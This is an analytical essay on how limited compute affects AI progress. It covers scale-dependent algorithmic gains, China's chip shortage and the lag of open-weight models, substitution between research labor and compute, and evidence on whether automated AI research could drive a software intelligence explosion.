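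Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that saves a factor of 2 in a run of 1e15 FLOP but a factor of 1,000 in a run of 1e25. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested whether savings grow with scale by comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16 FLOP. Someone who compared the designs at the smaller size one year and the larger size the next would record a fourfold improvement in methods, even if nobody had invented anything in between.

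Extended to runs of 1e23 FLOP, the gain is more than 20,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of it came from the switch to transformers, and most of the rest came from the discovery that models should train on more text per parameter. If this is right, much of the measured progress in methods came from using two old ideas at larger and larger scales, and that progress would fade if training runs stopped growing.

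The evidence is suggestive but limited. The largest experiments used about 1e18 FLOP, so the figure for 1e23 is an extrapolation by a factor of 100,000. The study also took its estimate for better data from earlier work and left out post-training. Ho points out that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

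Past progress may also have favoured large runs because developers with growing clusters wanted methods that suited those clusters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that in a long compute shortage, researchers might develop methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

### Doing without a larger training run

Many improvements to model design are modest on their own. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, changed how each layer of a model draws on earlier layers. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* (2026), a model with this change needed 20% less training compute to match an ordinary one. A developer would need about five such improvements a year to cut training compute to a third of the previous year's level.

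Mixture-of-experts designs save more. Inkling, an American model mentioned in Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion for each token. It therefore needs about a twenty-fourth as much arithmetic as an ordinary model of the same size, though it would usually perform somewhat worse. The chips still have to store every parameter, and at one byte each, Inkling's would fill more than three Nvidia B300s. The design therefore makes up for a shortage of processors much better than for a shortage of memory, which was the tighter limit in 2025.

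Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation lets a developer copy an ability with much less compute, but only after someone has trained a model that has it.

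Developers can also use extra compute when a model answers a question, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists among the ways to improve a system's outputs. Reasoning models do this by writing out long intermediate steps before they answer. Ho and Arden Berg estimated that the first reasoning models gave a gain equivalent to roughly ten times the training compute on GPQA and a set of mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares this to the gain from the transformer, at least on some tests.

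Reasoning uses compute every time a model answers. Generating a token takes about a third as many FLOP as training on one, so Llama 3.1 405B would match its training compute after generating about 47 trillion tokens. In spring 2026, AI providers worldwide were processing that many tokens in under three hours. Longer reasoning can therefore substitute for a larger training run with relatively little compute when a developer has a few very hard problems, such as mathematical proofs. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, it uses up the same scarce chips.

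GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with what was very likely a smaller training run. When Epoch AI explained why in September 2025, it predicted that GPT-6 would probably not use less compute than GPT-4.5. That prediction seems to have been right, since GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have used nearly 1e27 FLOP, about twice the largest run known in 2025. Better methods let OpenAI skip one increase in scale before it returned to larger runs.

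### China's shortage of chips

China is the closest thing to a natural experiment. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, so Chinese developers have had much less compute than their American rivals.

Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which cannot get the lithography machines that print the densest chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia, and that its main chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. The total computing power of Huawei's chips would therefore be roughly 25 times smaller. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also scarce, and Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei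 smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable HBM in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

The gap is also visible at individual sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used cooling equipment and Huawei's chip sales to estimate the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents (range 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The share is nearer 5% if Colossus 2 has the 1.5 million H100-equivalents listed on Epoch AI's dashboard.

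Washington has since loosened one export restriction, deciding to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) expected this to help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

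Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The best Chinese models are usually open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a closed model on public sale first reached its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot released its parameters a month earlier.

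Other measurements give longer gaps. The table adds figures from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *How far behind are open models?*, which compared 17 tests.

| Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Index of general tests | 3 months |
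| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

A gap of this size is about what a shortage of chips would produce if Chinese and American methods were equally good. If effective compute at the frontier grows ninefold a year, a company with 3.5 times less compute than the leader would reach each level about seven months late. At thirtyfold growth, the delay would be a little over four months. These figures suggest that Chinese developers have roughly matched American methods, but that the shortage of chips still delays them.

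Compute is clearly not the only thing that matters. Amazon has far more of it than Moonshot, but Amazon's open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure.

### Distilled answers and borrowed chips

Chinese developers may owe part of their progress to distilling American models. American security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese companies of doing this. Moonshot replied that Kimi K3's gains came mainly from original changes to the model's design, according to the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro still improved after American companies tightened their defences.

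Some evidence supports this view. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as K3 and that Moonshot gave it substantially more reinforcement learning compute. That would explain the improvement without any new distillation, but it doesn't show how much K3 itself relied on outputs from American models.

Chinese developers also have more compute than Huawei's output suggests. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance train their latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal for access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese provider. Renting chips abroad this way is legal under American law. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that foreign cloud services will give China the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. By Somala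 and Bye's figures, Huawei's entire 2026 output would equal about 750,000 H100s.

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia computing power to Chinese customers, has faced an investigation into whether its chips ended up in China. The company denies that they did, according to *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026).

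Releasing a model's parameters also saves its developer chips, because other companies can then run the model for users. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, describes American computing infrastructure as a platform for spreading Chinese models. Moonshot can therefore reach many users without supplying all the compute itself.

These sources of compute make it harder to isolate the effect of better methods. A developer can also concentrate its chips on a single training run. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China, despite its large overall deficit, has enough chips to match the size of a leading American training run, which was about 100,000 chips when CSIS wrote. Matching runs of millions of chips by 2030 would be much harder.

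### Test scores and the advantage of following

Developers can tune models to well-known tests, which makes open models' lag look shorter than it is. The difference between results on public and private tests suggests that this happens, and that the true lag is nearer to eight months than three. But tuning doesn't account for all of the catching up, because *How far behind are open models?* found open models less than a year behind even on private tests.

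Cybersecurity scores can mislead in the other direction. Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing the parameters, so a low score on such tests may reflect a safety decision.

The larger problem is that China has mostly followed other developers. A follower knows that an ability is within reach, can often see which approach worked, and avoids many of the leader's failed experiments. MIRI's estimate of a 16-fold yearly reduction in compute describes this kind of progress, since it is based on the smallest run that matches a level someone has already reached. At that rate, a developer who arrives seven months after the leader needs a fifth of the compute.

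A leading developer whose chip supply stopped growing would have nobody ahead of it to copy. Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to the front in October, scoring 55 on one index against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But every open model that Raschka lists trailed a closed model when it was released, and the closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

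The argument that a chip shortage would hold China back has been partly right. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have called limited access to advanced chips their major constraint, according to the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. Their companies have still stayed within months of the leading developers by matching their methods, learning from their results and renting some of the same chips.

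## Would limited compute stop AI from speeding up AI research?

AI systems are doing more of the research that leads to better AI methods. If they could do all of it, each improvement in software would let a company run more or smarter AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers might find the next improvement sooner. This kind of accelerating progress, in which AI improves AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed, is called a software intelligence explosion. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the chips that train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years they could run millions.

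The main objection is a physical-bottleneck argument with compute as the scarce input:

1. Better AI software comes from experiments.
2. Experiments need compute.
3. Compute is fixed in the short run.
4. Thinking cannot replace experiments.
5. So even millions of AI researchers would soon stop speeding up progress.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for experiments, and testing one idea takes 100 chips for a week. The company can test 1,000 ideas a week. A staff of 500 could test two ideas each per week, but a million AI researchers could each test only one idea every 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. The extra researchers could still help by choosing better ideas, designing better tests and learning more from the results. Once those gains run out, only more compute would allow faster progress. Progress might even slow, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first and the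 later ones take more experiments.

Few people dispute the first two premises, although some improvements need very little testing. The third is reasonable for a process that lasts months, since data centers take about two years to build and chip factories take longer. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth.

### A formula for the bottleneck

Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can replace another:

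Y = [a K^r + (1 − a) L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for research, and L is research labor, human or AI. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The number r sets the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which measures how easily labor can replace compute. An elasticity of 0.5 means that when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company uses about 0.5% more compute per researcher.

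If K and L both start at 1 and a is 0.5, Y also starts at 1. Suppose L then grows without limit while K stays at 1. If r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 0.5^(1/r). With r = −0.5, that limit is 0.5^(−2), or 4, so progress can never go faster than four times its starting speed. With r = −0.2, the limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32. There is no cap if r is positive or zero; at r = 0 the formula becomes the square root of KL.

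| r | Elasticity | Speed with 10 times the labor | Speed with 1,000 times the labor | Cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |

The value of r makes little difference at first. Ten times the labor speeds up progress by a factor of 2.3 to 3.2 in every row, so an early acceleration would be weak evidence of where it would end.

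Epoch AI researchers made the sceptical case using economists' estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing was 0.7. That corresponds to an r of about −0.4, which would cap AI progress at about six times today's speed. Tom Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), reports that estimates from across the economy put r between −1.2 and −0.15, which corresponds to caps of about 2 to 100 times today's speed.

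Studies of labor and capital in factories are weak evidence about AI research. The ratio of labor to capital in these studies typically varies about twofold, while a software intelligence explosion could multiply research labor by thousands. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity at AI companies themselves. They collected 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how the companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily replace labor, companies should buy so much of it that labor's share of research spending falls. If each is of little use without the other, labor's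 share should rise, because companies still need people to make use of the cheap compute.

Labor's share fell. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, well above 1, so the formula sets no cap. At that elasticity, if researchers' pay doubled relative to the price of compute, a company would use about six times as much research compute per worker.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, which assumes that companies training larger models also need larger experiments. The scarce input in this version is the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, which they calculated by dividing research compute by training compute. Those runs grew so quickly that each large experiment became more expensive, even though compute became cheaper. The cost of an experiment rose faster than pay, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would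 if they could not replace them with something else. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

The same spending therefore looks like easy substitution when the input is raw compute, and like no substitution when it is large experiments. The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments, which the second version is supposed to measure, never changes. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why it fits the data almost perfectly. The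 headcounts include staff who do no research, and some of the pay figures come from job adverts.

Whitfill and Wu found the same contrast when they repeated the analysis without the 2024 data, and again with only DeepMind's data. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, although it is below 1, where the formula caps the speed of research. The cap would be high, at more than 300 times the starting speed if a is 0.5.

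### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson accepts that compute could limit progress but thinks r is probably between −0.2 and 0, higher than most estimates from the rest of the economy. The main reason is that if software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, as long as the models in those experiments are no more capable than before. Both research inputs would then grow during a software intelligence explosion.

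A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that these grow as models improve. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has been falling for a decade, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet better methods kept coming. But the leading developers' own compute has grown much faster than the world's, which weakens this reply. OpenAI's grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. At 4.2-fold a year, the largest training runs would have grown about 18-fold in that time, so OpenAI could probably run about as many large experiments at the end as at the start.

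Researchers may also learn from much smaller experiments. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could also check experiments for bugs before running them and stop the unpromising ones early. Some improvements, such as better prompts or better software around a model, need little compute to test. Davidson argues that only one of these routes has to work, because researchers would concentrate on whichever made the best use of abundant labor. The economist Chad Jones has similarly suggested that whole economies reorganize production over time around their most abundant input. People take years to reorganize this way, but automated researchers might do it in days or weeks.

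Davidson also estimates r by considering how fast progress could go if trillions of superintelligent researchers joined a company tomorrow, rather than by using estimates from factories. Davidson finds a maximum below ten times today's speed implausible, which would rule out values of r below −0.3, and doubts a maximum below 30 times, which corresponds to an r of about −0.2. These are judgments informed by conversations with AI researchers. Davidson also cites a survey of eight researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee. If they are right, that change alone would exceed the 5.7-fold cap at r = −0.4.

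Running the formula in the other direction also gives odd results. With r = −0.4, a company with a hundredth of its researchers would make progress 25 times more slowly, but one with a hundred times as many would go only four times faster. That would mean companies today happen to have about the number of researchers at which extra labor begins to lose its value. The formula also treats compute and labor alike, so unlimited compute with today's staff could speed up progress only 5.7 times, which is hard to reconcile with companies buying ever more compute. But companies choose how much of each input to buy, so a rough balance between the two isn't surprising. And if the scarce input is the number of large experiments, companies have needed much more compute just to keep that number steady.

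The answer depends on what counts as labor, as one of Davidson's examples shows. In principle, enough AI researchers could work through the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads, so thinking could completely replace an experiment. Davidson calls this infeasible in practice. It also would not help with a fixed stock of chips, because AI researchers run on chips too. A language model uses far more compute to work through a multiplication in words than a chip uses to do it directly. Thinking saves compute only when it makes an experiment unnecessary or smaller.

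Davidson concluded that compute probably would not stop a software intelligence explosion in its early stages but could well do so after research labor had grown by several factors of ten. He put the chance of an explosion at 10% to 40%, despite the bottleneck. He defined an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. If better methods now cut the compute needed tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, that increase would equal five years of progress in one. Davidson called the note rough and thought further research might change his view.

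### How much compute past discoveries took

Past AI research gives some evidence about how large experiments need to be. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the original researchers had used on each. The researchers who introduced the transformer used about 4e19 FLOP for the experiments in their paper and trained their models on one machine with eight chips. Meta later used about a million times as much compute to train Llama 3.1 405B.

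A quarter of the improvements took almost no computation to develop, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same calculations. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time, such as ZeRO, a method for splitting training across chips, which took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. Barnett calculated that if researchers had been limited to eight H100s, or to the compute used to train GPT-2, they could still have developed about half of the improvements.

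But the experiments have been getting bigger. Each year, the FLOP used per improvement grew about 2.5-fold, while compute became only about 1.3 times cheaper. If these trends continue to 2028, the typical improvement will take about 1,000 H100s and 1e24 FLOP, or about a month at 40% of peak speed. If OpenAI gave half of its end-of-2025 compute to research, it could run about 870 of these experiments at once, or roughly 10,000 a year. That leaves a lot of room for discovery, but a million AI researchers could use many more experiments.

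Barnett's figures come from published successes, so they leave out failed experiments and much of the later work to check that a method still helps in larger models. They also exclude post-training and closed developers' private discoveries. But the researchers had no particular reason to save compute and could probably have managed with less.

In another study, *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested whether a method's benefits appear in small models at all. They trained small versions of GPT-2 with different improvements added and measured how much less compute each version needed to reach the same loss as the unmodified model. A figure of 2 means the version needed half the compute, and a figure below 1 means it needed more.

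| Change to the model | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer normalization, which steadies the numbers inside the network | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings, which encode the order of the tokens | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster way to compute attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which skips some comparisons between tokens | 0.52 | 0.96 |

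Sanderson and colleagues classify the first group as compute-independent, because the changes help at any model size, and the two attention methods in the last rows as compute-dependent, because they mainly help large models. They also classify the transformer as compute-dependent, and estimate from published results that it cut the compute needed 20- to 50-fold. The small experiments are consistent with this classification but don't establish it. The two attention methods did better in the larger model than in the smaller one, but neither beat the unmodified model at either size, and the larger model was only about twice the size of the smaller. The benefits of the supposedly compute-independent changes also shrank as the model grew.

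Josephson (2025), who co-wrote the study, reaches a sceptical conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent improvements account for perhaps 99% of the total gains so far, so an AI that could find only compute-independent ones would make much slower progress. Responding to Davidson, Josephson says that what leading companies consider a small experiment now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most researchers had a few years ago. Experiments of that size probably reveal which methods will work at scale. But this reply undermines much of the bottleneck argument, because a company with more than a million H100-equivalents can run thousands of such experiments at once.

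The transformer is the best test case because both sides cite it. Its largest gains came in huge models, but its advantage was already clear in the original paper, in translation models trained on eight chips. So researchers can sometimes discover a method at small scale even if it helps mostly at large scale. But nobody knows how many good methods looked bad in small tests and were never tried in larger ones. In the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, sparse attention nearly doubled the compute needed by the smaller model, so a researcher who tested only that model would have dropped the method.

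Gundlach and colleagues raise the same concern in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They also found that improvements combine poorly. The separate gains from the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, multiplied to a predicted 21.7-fold saving in compute, but the changes together saved only 7.9-fold. Automated researchers who combined hundreds of small improvements might therefore gain much less than the individual results suggested.

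Past progress may also overstate what is possible with fixed compute, if much of the gain came from using old ideas at larger scales. For training runs of about 1e16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better methods may have cut the compute needed only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give over the same period. That estimate leaves out post-training, where automated researchers might find much larger gains.

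### When improvements get harder to find

Even if labor can replace compute, progress accelerates only if improvements do not become harder to find faster than research effort grows. Forethought illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers, and after the next doubling they can run four. What happens next depends on how many papers each further doubling takes:

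| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Time | Papers needed if each takes 1.5 times as many | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

In the first case, progress keeps slowing. In the second, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and all of them together take only eight months. Efficiency would then be infinite, so the model must stop applying before that, as software approaches the hardware's physical limits. The dividing line between the two cases is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

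Economists express this as the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if returns are above 1 and fades if they are below 1. Epoch AI's central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.6 for how much practice reinforcement learning needs. Forethought raised its estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for post-training and new abilities. It then lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had growing amounts of compute, which researchers in a software intelligence explosion would not have.

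The size of that last adjustment matters a lot. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill calculated returns from OpenAI's growth after it released ChatGPT. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They assumed that software efficiency improved threefold a year, and gave compute a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of research spending. On those figures, total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, which puts returns just below 1.

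During a software intelligence explosion, only the labor input would grow. If compute has a weight of two thirds and r is 0, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 26%, so returns have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. Ho and Whitfill found that all their estimates fell below 1 once they divided them by three. Forethought in effect divided by two, which implies a weight of one half on compute. Dividing its original range of 1 to 4 by three instead gives 0.3 to 1.3, which makes acceleration possible but unlikely. Limited compute can therefore prevent an explosion even when the formula sets no cap on speed.

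If r is below 0, research effort has a ceiling. Whitfill and Wu show that progress can then accelerate indefinitely only if improvements become easier to find as software gets better. They consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then also produce an explosion.

These calculations hold the amount of experimental work fixed. If better software reduces the compute needed to run experiments as much as it reduces the compute needed to run AI researchers, both inputs grow together and the threshold for acceleration falls back to 1. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size or need larger ones as the best models grow.

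The estimates of returns are also unreliable. OpenAI's researchers use ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so counting only OpenAI's inputs may make returns look too low. Ho and Whitfill add that the underlying model comes from studies of whole economies, where research inputs grow by a few percent a year. The model doesn't limit how much research can happen at once, so it predicts almost instant progress if there are enough researchers, even though some experiments can't begin until others finish.

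Training a new model also takes months, and extra researchers do not shorten the wait. A developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. For example, Forethought describes a 30-fold gain that makes a run three times shorter and leaves a tenfold gain for a better model. Forethought expects training time to delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent one, but each shorter run means a smaller improvement in the model.

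*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that only software improves. It adds two feedback loops, one in which progress in one research field helps others and one in which a richer economy pays for more research. It finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. But this growth can depend on new chips and the factories that make them, so it isn't the same as a software intelligence explosion.

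Ho and Whitfill think experiments are the best way to settle the narrower question. One would give researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare how many improvements they find. Another would test whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones, but only the few companies with enough chips for a leading training run could run it at full scale.

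## What does the record imply for automated AI research?

Estimates of how easily research labor can replace compute vary too much to show whether a chip shortage would stop AI from speeding up AI research. Earlier shortages offer a different kind of evidence. Analysts warned that training text, chip packaging or power would run short, and they were often right, but the best models kept improving. Whether models would also keep improving through a compute shortage depends on how developers got past the earlier ones.

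### What got developers past earlier shortages

Forecasters could measure a scarce input but could not foresee methods that nobody had tried. Villalobos and colleagues, for example, raised their estimate of the supply of good text after filtered web pages turned out to work well. Scarcity also changed what people worked on. Developers learned to rephrase web pages when good text ran short, and xAI rented generators when grid power was slow to arrive. Researchers with growing budgets have had little reason to design experiments that use less compute, so a compute shortage might lead to similar savings. Hundreds of thousands of automated researchers could search for those savings at once.

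However, developers often used compute to get past the other shortages. Rephrasing uses compute to produce text, reinforcement learning uses it to produce training data, and gas generators let a company switch on more chips. The table covers whether each remedy would have worked with the same number of working chips.

| Shortage | How developers coped | Would it have worked with chips fixed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
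| Money for larger runs | Higher spending, longer runs | Only the longer runs, up to about nine months |
| Good text | Filtering, repetition, rephrasing | Yes, with a little extra compute for rephrasing |
| Little information per reinforcement learning attempt | More attempts, better tasks | Only the better tasks |
| Slow attempts at long tasks | Overlapping updates, partial credit | Mostly |
| Packaging and memory | More factory capacity | No |
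| Grid power | Generators on site | No |
| Compute for applying new methods at GPT-4.5's scale | New post-training methods on a smaller model | Yes |
| Chips in China | Matching American methods, copying, renting abroad | Partly, but the renting added chips |

Filtering, rephrasing and post-training are changes to data and software, the kind of work automated researchers would do. But about three quarters of the growth in training compute since 2018 came from buying more computing time, and better software could not have replaced the factories that made the hardware.

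The physical remedies were also slow. Packaging plants and large data centers took one to two years to build, and even xAI's quick start in Memphis depended on an existing building. A software intelligence explosion could end before a company finished building anything in response.

However, the stock of chips would still grow during that year, because companies have already ordered so many. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expected its data-center capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to more than 10 in 2027. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. This growth is compatible with the bottleneck argument, which requires only that compute grow far more slowly than the number of AI researchers.

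That growth also weakens the comparison. Developers found all the software remedies in the table while their compute for experiments was increasing, and some of the gains may have depended on that increase, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho calls this argument suggestive and the evidence for it shaky, and thinks automated researchers could plausibly overcome the limit. So the record is fairly good evidence that software can get more out of a fixed stock of chips, but much weaker evidence of how much more or how quickly, because no leading developer has had to rely on a fixed stock.

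### What AI companies have seen so far

AI already does a good deal of research work. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but cautioned that this almost certainly overstates the gain. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

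OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A November follow-up showed that such systems perform unevenly across tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models.

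METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best outside evidence on whether this work makes the models improve faster. Between August and October 2026, METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on its version of Epoch AI's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

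Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against the extreme view that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments. It does not show what would happen if compute were fixed, because Anthropic's compute was still growing quickly.

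Anthropic was more cautious in public, saying in an August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR saw the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than twofold. Suppose growing compute and better methods each supplied half of progress before. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Methods depend on both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labor has to rise ninefold to triple the pace of improvement in methods, because that pace rises with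 the square root of labor. Cotra's range for this step is fourfold to ninefold. Improvements also get harder to find, which pushes the estimate to about tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the answer depends on the weight given to labor. If that weight is one third instead of one half, tripling the pace takes 27 times the labor. One third is also closer to labor's share of research spending.

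Self-reports are also a weak measure of productivity gains. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. It took the claim to mean that Anthropic would do equally well if its technical staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, and judged this very unlikely.

Even if the tenfold estimate is right, it doesn't show where the acceleration would end. A tenfold rise in labor speeds up progress about equally with or without a cap in the formula, so the observed doubling fits both the sceptics' and the optimists' numbers.

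### Where the compute goes, and what limits researchers

OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users. A company could run more experiments by moving chips from serving users to research, but only once. If OpenAI stopped serving customers entirely, it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips, and its research compute would roughly double, the same increase as six months of growth at a fourfold yearly rate.

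New compute is a larger source. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said that about a third of the compute coming online was for OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with the 15% to 20% of the world's working stock that the two held at the end of 2025.

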